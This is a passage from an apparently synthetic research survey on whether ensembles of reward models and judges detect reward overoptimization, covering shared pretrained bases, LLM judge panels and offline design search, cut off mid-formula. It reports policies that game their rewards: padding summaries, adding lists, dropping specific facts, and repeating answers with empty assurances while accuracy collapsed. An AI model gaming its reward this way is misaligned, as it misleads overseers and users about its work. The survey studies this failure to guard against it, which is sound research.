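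In full fine-tuning, h(x) changes as well. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) finds that the representation changes only in directions that the training inputs span and stays the same as in the base in other directions. The output layer adapts to the changed features, so it may fit the unchanged ones badly, which can increase the error on unfamiliar inputs. Members that share a base would all apply new output layers to the same unchanged features in those other directions.

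### Do members from one base stay close together?

The approximation is only useful if fine-tuned networks stay near the base. Researchers often run a related test on the loss surface, which is the training or test loss as a function of the network's weights. They take two trained networks, mix their weights in varying proportions and measure how well each mixture performs. If every mixture performs well, the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. If performance drops sharply in between, a barrier separates them. A barrier means that the approximation fails somewhere between the two networks, because the usual losses are convex when the output is linear in the weights, and a convex loss cannot have a barrier.

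*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compares networks fine-tuned from a base trained on ImageNet with networks trained from random weights. The networks learned to classify chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick drawings. Two networks fine-tuned from the same base generally had no barrier between them. Two networks trained from random weights did have a barrier, even when they began from identical weights, so a shared starting point prevents the barrier only if it is already trained.

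The fine-tuned pairs also made more of the same mistakes. For photographs, the distance between their weights was 193, compared with 815 for the pairs trained from scratch. The gap was much smaller for chest X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255. Two networks can evidently share a basin and still compute different features, because the fine-tuned X-ray networks differed a good deal in their later layers. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical features, they scored 0.82 in the first main block of layers and 0.16 in the last.

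*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev et al., 2023) compared an ensemble of five image networks fine-tuned from one base with an ensemble of five fine-tuned from separate bases, which were pretrained on the same ImageNet data. The ensemble with separate bases was more accurate on every task. The gain was largest on SUN-397, a set of photographs of scenes, where accuracy rose from 62.2% to 64.7%. On CIFAR-10, where both ensembles were more than 97% accurate, the gain was only 0.17 percentage points.

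They then tried to get the missing variety from a single base, using larger learning rates and longer training to push the members out of the basin. The members became more varied, but each lost accuracy on test images while still fitting the training images, and the ensemble got worse. Members apparently have to stay near the base to benefit from what it learned. Variety mattered more on distorted photographs, where ensembles of very similar members gained almost nothing from additional members. The experiments measured accuracy but did not test whether the networks disagreed more where they were wrong.

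### When members from one base diverge

Text classifiers provide the best counterexample to the idea that a shared base makes ensemble members alike. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

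The team then tested the 100 copies on sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails, which is to assume that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, so an ensemble of them would often have disagreed, as it should.

The same networks all failed on passive sentences. They had to recognize, for example, that "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor". Guessing would get 50% of these right, but the 100 copies averaged 1% and the best got 4%. An ensemble of them would have been almost unanimous and almost always wrong. Even on the ordinary test, all 100 copies were wrong on 526 of 9,815 examples, though McCoy and colleagues think some of those were labeled incorrectly.

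Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the loss surface between these networks and found two separate basins. Networks in one basin tended to ignore word order, while those in the other used some grammar. Longer training of similar networks on a paraphrase task moved a few near the boundary into the other basin, but those well inside a basin became more firmly separated. The single basin that Neyshabur and colleagues found with images therefore does not always occur. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that the two groups differ mainly in BERT's later layers, which is consistent with early layers staying close to the base.

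McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variation. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) made this testable by pretraining BERT 25 times with different random seeds. On sentences where shortcuts of this kind fail, two fine-tuned networks gave the same answer 88.3% of the time if they shared a base and 81.9% if they did not. Sharing a base thus cut disagreement by about a third, from 18.1% to 11.7%. Most of the agreement remained with separate bases, so it must have come from what those bases still had in common, such as the architecture and the training text.

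### A first warning for reward models

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of whether a finetune ensemble's uncertainty predicts its errors when it scores text. Their main base was a language model with 417 million parameters, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher. They gave each member a new random output layer, then fine-tuned the member on people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. They also varied the data between members, leaving out each comparison with 50% probability and counting the remaining ones double.

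They first used the ensemble for active learning, in which a model helps choose which examples people label. At each step, the method drew 16 unlabelled comparisons at random and picked the one that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096. One version picked the comparison on which the members disagreed most. Another chose a member at random and picked the comparison containing the summary that member scored highest. A third picked the comparison with the predicted probability closest to 50%, regardless of disagreement. None did significantly better than choosing at random.

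This failure could have had other causes, such as all the comparisons being about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving tested the disagreement directly. They trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a smaller set of comparisons, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and measured each prediction's error as its KL divergence from the truth.

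The rank correlation between disagreement and error was low throughout. This correlation is 1 if the two put all inputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In the best case, on news articles instead of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. Varying the data made no significant difference. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the weak correlation.

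A correlation of 0.36 is weak, but even an ideal ensemble, whose disagreement always equals the true error variance, would not reach 1, because the variance predicts only the typical size of an error. If the errors are normal and their variances are log-normal, with two thirds of them within a factor of 2.7 of the median, the ideal ensemble's disagreement would have a rank correlation of only about 0.45 with the squared errors. This maximum would be higher if the inputs varied more in difficulty. Active learning also failed, which makes the result more worrying than the correlation alone would.

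The reward model used as ground truth probably came from the same pretrained base as the ensemble members, so the test may also have missed errors inherited from that base.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one base. They described a trade-off in which a member must stay close to the base to learn from few examples, but doing so limits the variety an ensemble needs. They did not test their suspicion by training members from several bases, but other researchers later did. Extrapolating from the rise between 3 and 42 members, Gleave and Irving also suggested that thousands might be enough, though even that many would not reveal an error that all the members inherit.

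### What reward models inherit

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that reward models keep preferences from their base models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. The models scored single-word answers to 54 prompts, half of them variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two kinds of value, agency (individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends").

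For the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. These differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard, but they were relative, as Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. They averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and had no agency words.

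The bases showed the same pattern before anyone had turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a Llama and a Gemma model gave to each word, and found the difference in both the original pretrained versions and the versions trained to follow instructions. They also asked what reward would turn one model into the other. In theory, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its reward, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as an implied reward. To keep very rare words from dominating, they weighted it by the average probability:

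½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is the Gemma model's probability for a word and q is the Llama model's. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

The ten public reward models differed in their training as well as their bases, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs on a different dataset with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and its gap with the others did not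 close even with the largest dataset. Two public reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the base's abilities.

Christian and colleagues did not build ensembles, but their results have a fairly clear implication for them. Five reward models fine-tuned from the same Llama model would probably all lean towards agency, and their disagreement would not show it. A comparison between bases can. Suppose the average score difference between two answers is m₁ for members from one base and m₂ for members from another, and the true difference is q. Then

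|m₁ − q| + |m₂ − q| ≥ |m₁ − m₂|

so at least one of the two groups is wrong by half the gap or more. The gap doesn't show which group is wrong, and it misses any error that both bases share. Nor does a preference for "freedom" over "love" have an obvious true value to compare it with. The evidence also comes mostly from one-word answers, and people usually ask reward models to score much longer ones.

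Llama and Gemma have different developers, architectures and training text, so the gap between them may be much larger than the gap between two bases that differ only in their random seed. A pretrain ensemble that varies only the seed might therefore reveal only part of what each base contributes.

### Cheaper ensembles depend on the same base

Several designs reduce the cost of an ensemble by having the members share even more.

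| Design | What the members share | What differs | Gives disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning | The starting weights | The output layer and the changes to all weights | Yes |
| One encoder, several output layers | The whole network up to the output layer | The output layer | Yes |
| LoRA members | The base's weights, which stay fixed | Small additions to those weights | Yes |
| Weight averaging | The starting weights | Nothing after averaging | No |

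With a shared encoder, the network computes the representation h(x) once, and several output layers each turn it into a score. The variance of the scores is h(x)ᵀCh(x), where C is the covariance matrix of the output weights. If two responses have the same representation, each output layer gives them the same score, however much fine-tuning has changed the encoder. Separately fine-tuned members could at least have learned different representations.

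LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each large weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA member of rank 32 stores about 262,000 new numbers, 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. B usually starts at zero, so every member initially computes exactly what the base does, except in the output layer. Christian and colleagues used rank-32 LoRA in their own training runs, so their results apply most directly to members of this kind. Full fine-tuning might have erased more of the base's preferences.

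Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned networks into one, and WARM, short for weight-averaged reward models, applies this to reward models. The approximation for small weight changes explains why it can work. If J members have weight changes Δ₁, …, Δ_J, a network with the average change computes

f₀(x) + φ₀(x)·(1/J) Σ Δⱼ = (1/J) Σ [f₀(x) + φ₀(x)·Δⱼ]

which is the average of the members' predictions, at the cost of running one network. The result is a single score that still contains the shared error, with no disagreement from which to calculate a penalty. The members need a common base because a mixture of weights from separate basins usually performs badly.

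Averaging the weights of networks in one basin does not always help. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned image networks independently from one base and averaged their weights. The averaged network was no better than a single network, although an ensemble of the same networks was. Averaging worked better when they fine-tuned one network first and then trained the others from it. The averaged network then matched the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary photographs and beat it on distorted ones. The networks that averaged best were therefore even more closely related than the members of an ordinary fine-tuned ensemble.

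A recent successor to WARM merges parts of a network instead of whole networks. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) makes eight copies, called "experts", of some of the base's layers. One expert is always active, and a small learned router chooses which of the others to use for each piece of text. After training on human preferences, *UMM-RM* merges the experts into one ordinary network, with a weight of 0.75 on the expert that was always active.

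Fu and Xue trained policies with reinforcement learning, using either the merged model or another reward model built on TinyLlama, a base with 1.1 billion parameters. The other reward models included ensembles of four members with different seeds, combined by the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty, and a WARM model averaged from three members. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored the policies' responses. Policies trained with merged models that had used four or six routed experts at a time generally scored higher than those trained with any of the alternatives.

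These results are encouraging about efficiency but are weaker evidence about shared error. The judge was trained on the same human labels as the models it judged, so it may have missed the mistakes they had in common. All the reward models were also weak. On one set of comparisons about helpfulness, the best merged model agreed with people 57.6% of the time, the best ensemble 55.0% and a single model 44.6%, which is worse than guessing. The judge's scores still peaked and then fell, so merging did not entirely prevent overoptimization. Fu and Xue note that ensembles and weight averaging can both remain vulnerable when the individual reward models have similar biases, and their own experts all begin as copies of the same layers.

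## What happened when language models were optimized against reward-model ensembles?

Two research teams optimized language models against reward-model ensembles in late 2023 and reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues found that conservative aggregation practically eliminated overoptimization. Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced it, but that some flawed behaviors remained because every member rewarded them. The teams used different kinds of labels, which probably explains much of the difference.

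### When a larger model supplies the labels

Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive because they would have to rate new responses throughout the optimization. Coste and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model, following a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). The gold model labels the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scores the responses that those smaller models select. Coste and colleagues treat these scores as the responses' true quality.

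The gold model had 7 billion parameters and had learned from human preferences. The policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. For a second version of the dataset, the team flipped 25% of the labels at random to match roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. Each ensemble had five members, usually with 44 million parameters each. All five learned from the same labels, including any flipped ones.

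For best-of-n, the team generated up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With flipped labels, gold quality eventually fell when the team chose responses by the mean of the five scores, but not when it used the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With correct labels, choosing with ensembles again gave better responses than choosing with single models, but overoptimization was hard to see even with 12,500 candidates. The clearest best-of-n evidence for using the minimum or the variance penalty therefore comes from the runs with flipped labels.

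Coste and colleagues report improvements of up to about 75% in the gold score, but a reward score has no natural zero, so such percentages mean little. Win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the response chosen by the minimum rule beat a single model's choice on 58.3% of prompts. The plain mean's choice won on 57.8%, even though the quality of its choices had already begun to fall. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the ensembles won on about 73% of prompts.

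The team ran a harder test using reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. With a small penalty weight of 0.01, they stopped it with no visible loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. The result held when the team extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

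This worked because it discouraged the policy from moving towards responses that only some members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times while a policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty.

The ensembles missed factual errors in some sample answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Policies trained with the conservative rules gave more normal answers and named the right airport, but one put it 43 miles away and another put it 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. A network with 44 million parameters has probably not learned such distances, so an ensemble of five would not give these answers lower scores for the mistake.

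Four members did noticeably better than three, but five did hardly better than four. This fits a result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. If the members share no bias, the gap between the ensemble's policy and the ideal one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√J, where J is the number of members. Going from four members to five lowers 1/√J by only 11%.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) repeated the design with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. PPO against a single reward model again led to overoptimization, and using one network with three output layers as the ensemble largely prevented it. Because even such closely related members differed enough for this to work, the errors that lead to overoptimization in this design are probably mostly specific to individual members.

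### When the members have separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and varied the ensemble members more. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The pretraining seed determined each network's initial weights and which part of a large web-text collection it was trained on. They then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

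The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (a benchmark called TL;DR), replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. On held-out data, the 25 models for each task were almost equally accurate, so ordinary validation gave no reason to prefer one over another. The largest models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

Differences appeared once the models had to choose. The team let one reward model pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored its choice with the other reward models. For the largest models on TL;DR, the average scores were:

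| Who scores the summary | A random summary | The best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Models fine-tuned from the same base | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Models fine-tuned from other bases | 0.67 | 2.35 |

These gaps give a rough measure of two parts of the error described earlier. The fine-tuning seed accounts for about 0.25 of the excess score (2.88 − 2.63) and the base for about 0.28 (2.63 − 2.35). For the 770-million-parameter models, the figures are 0.16 and 0.40. A finetune ensemble would therefore miss more than half of the excess score that can be detected with models from other bases. No comparison in the table can measure the part of the error that all 25 models share.

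The reward models also often chose different summaries. Two of the largest models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared a base and in 26% if they did not. Random picks would match in less than 2% of cases. During RLHF, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries also diverged, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from different bases. This fits the assumption behind using ensembles, that disagreement rises as the policy moves away from its starting point.

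To compare ensembles, the team used T5-XXL, a still larger reward model trained on the same human labels. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the chosen summary scored higher than one from the original policy. These are the TL;DR results for best-of-64 when the ensembles used the mean:

| Size of each member | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
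| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every model size, pretraining the ensemble's members separately helped more than only fine-tuning them separately. But a single 770-million-parameter model beat five 220-million-parameter models by about seven points, even though the five have more parameters in total. Five medium-sized models did about as well as a single large one. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore do better to train one larger reward model, although an ensemble also shows where its members disagree.

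The choice of aggregation rule made little difference, and the mean usually performed best or close to it. With the largest pretrain ensemble, the minimum reached 88.3% on TL;DR. Conservative rules did slightly better on that task only when the ensemble members were smaller.

RLHF moved the policies much further than best-of-n did. The next table gives the T5-XXL scores of policies trained for helpfulness with the smallest reward models, at four values of the KL penalty weight λ.

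| λ | Single model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretrain ensemble delayed the decline and made it much smaller. Subtracting the standard deviation did not help at the weakest penalty, where the pretrain ensemble's policy scored 0.64 instead of 1.22. With larger members, policies trained on pretrain ensembles showed no decline over the tested range, at least according to T5-XXL.

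### Habits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies had become very different from both the original policy and the human-labelled responses. They compared a policy trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble with policies trained on each of its members alone.

In the helpfulness preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training, lists made up about 50% of the responses from the policy optimized against the ensemble and from the policies optimized against three of its five members. On TL;DR, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. When policies were trained for factual accuracy on news summaries, their summaries became short and lost most of their specific detail, and the share that contained numbers dropped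 quickly for every member.

Of the three cases, the lists are the weakest evidence of a shared error, because two members' policies did not adopt them to the same extent. Those members may have rewarded lists less, in which case the minimum rule might have helped, or their policies may have found another way to score well. The team showed these habits only for the mean.

The people who rated summaries for the training data slightly preferred longer ones. All the ensemble members seem to have learned this preference and applied it to summaries far longer than any those people had rated. The same problem occurred with the padded responses described earlier.

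The missing numbers have a different cause. A summary with fewer specific claims is less likely to contain a false one, so the reward models may have scored factual accuracy correctly. The mistake was to reward only accuracy when readers also want information. Even a perfect reward model for accuracy would have given these summaries high scores, so no amount of variety among the ensemble members would have exposed the problem.

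As a general explanation, Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the members' scores barely favor one response over another. They suggest that optimization moves the policy away from that boundary, into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. This explanation is consistent with how simpler networks behave beyond their training data, but the team did not test it directly. One test would be to lengthen summaries step by step without adding information, and check whether all the members' scores rise together while their spread stays small.

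### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | A gold model, with or without random flips | People |
| Differences between members | Output layer and data order | Fine-tuning seed, or pretraining seed |
| Largest member | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |
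| Main judge | The gold model itself | A larger model trained on the same labels |

The random flips gave the ensembles in the first study an error they were well suited to remove. Suppose the gold model prefers response A to response B with probability p. After flipping 25% of the labels, the probability becomes

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

Randomly flipping 25% of the labels turns a 90% preference for response A into a 70% preference, so A is still the likelier winner. The flips weaken preferences without reversing them or favouring any particular kind of response, so a reward model with enough data would still learn which response is better. With limited data, each member of the ensemble fits some of the flips by accident. All the members saw the same flips, so they could share part of this error. But Coste and colleagues found that the variance between members was much higher from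 the start when the labels were noisy, so much of the error must have been specific to individual members.

Human mistakes are less random, and every ensemble member learns the preferences that raters share, such as a preference for long answers. The gold model probably learned some of these preferences from people too, but the first study used its scores to define quality. If it scores long answers higher, members that do the same are correct by definition. The study therefore could not have revealed the patterns that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

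The amount of search does not explain why the results differ. Best-of-12,500 searches much harder than best-of-64, with a KL divergence of up to 8.4 instead of 3.2, yet the study that used it reported more optimistic results. The comparison is less clear for reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues tracked quality during a training run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each value of λ. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at that distance from the starting policy. Measurements during a run could therefore miss some of the exploitation that longer training would produce.

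### When the judge makes the same mistake

T5-XXL was trained on the same labels as the reward models it was used to evaluate, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2-Large, another Google language model, which was not trained on those labels. They prompted it to choose the better of two responses, presented the pair in both orders, and took a majority vote over repeated answers.

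With PaLM-2 as the judge, ensembles again beat single reward models in best-of-n selection. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles on TL;DR but not on helpfulness. For RLHF, PaLM-2's ratings showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point. A developer who relied on a judge trained on the same preferences would have overestimated how well the policies performed.

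A separately built judge can still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, Llama and Mistral, as judges of the same responses. The correlation between the judges' rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank the responses in opposite orders. The estimated loss from letting an ensemble choose was 4.0 using one judge and 7.3 using the other. Because the judges disagree this much, neither estimate deserves much trust.

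Judges from different companies can also share an error because they follow the same instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied policies trained with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks for each response. Each policy trained on one model's verdicts, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the results.

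After the policy was trained on medical questions with a strong checking model, the panel used the rubric to compare its answers with the original model's and rated the trained policy's answers higher on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel rated the original model's answers higher on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, and very little was on errors to avoid. A larger panel using the same rubric would probably have rated the trained policy's answers higher too.

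In the same study, a weak checking model wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as a strong one, but the two made almost the same mix of mistakes. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated or was only on the right topic. Two such models might therefore have similar weaknesses, although a similar mix of mistakes does not prove that they err on the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may share some of these weaknesses.

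Rising scores from a stronger judge can also be hard to interpret. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained on small judges that answered without reasoning showed severe reward hacking according to a larger judge. When the small judges reasoned first, the larger judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The two sets of scores alone cannot show whether the policies learned to write better responses or found a style that both judges overrate. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking similarly, as the gap between the training judge's score and that of a stronger judge from another model family, and cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

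### Larger models as a panel of judges

More recent work often replaces trained reward models with judges, which are large language models prompted to score responses. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the scores of two judges and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The policy scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone and 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. Training on the average of the two judges' scores gave 0.307, which is worse than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

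Disagreement was more useful as a filter. When the two judges differed strongly on a response, the researchers replaced its reward with the average for the other responses to that prompt, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it. A conservative rule would have lowered its score. Filtering out about 5% of responses raised the result from 0.307 to 0.347. The best version paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini and gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain. It reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

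GPT-4o-mini was also the main judge of the final responses, which could have favoured this version, but the version still came first when the team regraded the responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. A greater concern is that the team chose the threshold using 1,000 of the test prompts. On those prompts, the score was 0.314 with no filtering, 0.273 with 2% of responses filtered, and 0.330 with 5% filtered. It is hard to see why a lighter filter would lower the score so much, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the variation. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with fixed answers, the team averaged five runs and found no significant advantage over the best single judge.

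A filter of this kind cannot remove a preference that both judges share, such as one for long answers. The untrained policy's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters about 4% of the time. After training on a single judge, that share ranged from 16% to 97%, depending on which of four judges was used. Liu and colleagues also warn that the filter could discard a response because one judge correctly noticed a safety problem.

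### Tasks with answers that can be checked

Afrin and Shihab first tested four reward models from three families and found an effective ensemble size of only about 1.5. They measured the errors against another reward model, though, and its noise may have lowered the figure. They then ran a small best-of-n test on mathematics problems with known answers, which don't need a judge.

The later test used 320 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, including 120 for the final comparison. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five judges scored them. Only about 3% of the solutions were correct, and only 44 of the 120 problems had at least one correct solution.

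Choosing by the mean of the five judges' scores gave a correct solution for 12 problems. Using the minimum score, a penalty for disagreement or a weighting based on the judges' error correlations gave 13 each, but a difference of one problem is too small to show which rule is better. The single judge that had performed best on separate data picked a correct solution for 9. Compared with the average single judge, using all five raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The ensemble reduced overrating more clearly than it improved the choice of solution.

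This is a narrow test, with one task and a very weak policy. Afrin and Shihab also tried to derive a guaranteed limit on the error from their measurements, but the 80 problems they had set aside were far too few. They estimate a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs of solutions. In a separate pilot, they chose the training prompts on which the judges disagreed most, but three pairs of training runs showed no reliable benefit. Gleave and Irving had found much the same for active learning.

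In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same kind of problem. The only reward was the log probability that a language model would answer yes to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy on GSM8K first rose from about 30% to more than 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances that no other conclusion was possible.

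The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded.

Averaging logarithms is already a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give yes a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average reward is −1.16, which is lower than the −0.69 a solution would receive if all four gave 0.5. A trick that worked on only three evaluators would therefore have got a low reward as long as the fourth gave yes a probability near zero. The test is weakened by the fact that the policy was one of its own evaluators and changed during training, so the panel was not fully independent of it.

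Giving the evaluator some correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by including the correct answer in the evaluation prompt for 1% of the training questions, and accuracy remained stable when they did so for 10%. They suggest that these questions anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. So few may have been enough partly because the reward is a logarithm, which has no lower limit. If the evaluator is given the right answer and assigns a wrong solution a probability of 0.0001, the reward is −9.2. Over a hundred questions, that one result lowers the average reward by about as much as the policy could raise it by increasing the evaluator's probability on the other 99 from 0.9 to nearly 1.

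## Does the same failure appear when ensembles guide design, simulation and control?

Ensemble members also share mistakes when they guide design, simulation and control. The surrogate models in these fields are usually networks trained from scratch, so a shared pretrained base cannot be the cause. But disagreement between members gave a useful warning in several studies, and in control, ensembles beat other methods once researchers changed how the members were trained.

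### Climbing the predictions

Offline model-based optimization searches for a good design using only past measurements and a surrogate model. The simplest method starts from a past design and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the predicted score. With an ensemble, that score can be the mean or the minimum of the members' predictions.

Suppose a design has two adjustable numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its true score is 10 − x₁² − x₂². The best design is (0, 0), with a score of 10. Five surrogates have learned this function, but all of them wrongly add 2x₁, and each also adds a different multiple of x₂ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). The search starts at (0, 1) and climbs the surrogates' mean prediction, moving by a quarter of its gradient at each step.

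| Step | Design (x₁, x₂) | Mean prediction | True score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 10.50 | 9.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | 10.88 | 9.38 | 0.18 |
| 3 | (0.88, 0.13) | 10.97 | 9.22 | 0.09 |
| End | (1, 0) | 11.00 | 9.00 | 0.00 |

The true score improves at first, then falls back to where it began, while the predicted score keeps rising. The ensemble's disagreement falls to zero, so an engineer watching it would grow more confident as the design got worse.

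The lowest of the five predictions is the mean minus |x₂|, so maximizing it also leads to (1, 0), as does maximizing the mean minus any multiple of the standard deviation. A conservative rule discourages the search from moving in directions where the members disagree, but not in directions where they agree. The search stops only where the true score falls as fast as the shared error rises.

How often this failure ruins a real search depends on the task. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compared search methods on a wide range of design problems and found that even simple gradient ascent on a surrogate did comparatively well, so some surrogates are evidently good enough to guide a search. But an engineer who cannot measure new designs has no direct way to tell which ones, and *Design-Bench* lists choosing models and settings without new measurements as an open problem.

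Conservative objective models, which Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2021, attack the error during training instead of looking for it in the disagreement. They add a penalty to the surrogate's loss:

α × (average prediction on designs the search reaches − average prediction on past designs)

In the example, the search moves towards x₁ = 1. If the past designs have x₁ near 0, the penalty lowers the slope in x₁, even though all five surrogates agree on that slope. This is because the penalty depends on how new inputs compare with old ones, not on whether the surrogates agree. But it would lower the slope equally if x₁ really did improve the design. If α is too large, the search stays close to designs the engineer already has.

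### Why one robot needed 500 networks

Offline reinforcement learning poses a similar problem for control. A policy must learn to steer a robot from recordings, without trying new actions. A value network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. If the network overrates an action that is missing from the recordings, the policy will choose it, and there will be no trials to correct the mistake.

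The error can also spread, because the network trains on its own later estimates. The training target for a recorded step is

r + γQ(s′, a′)

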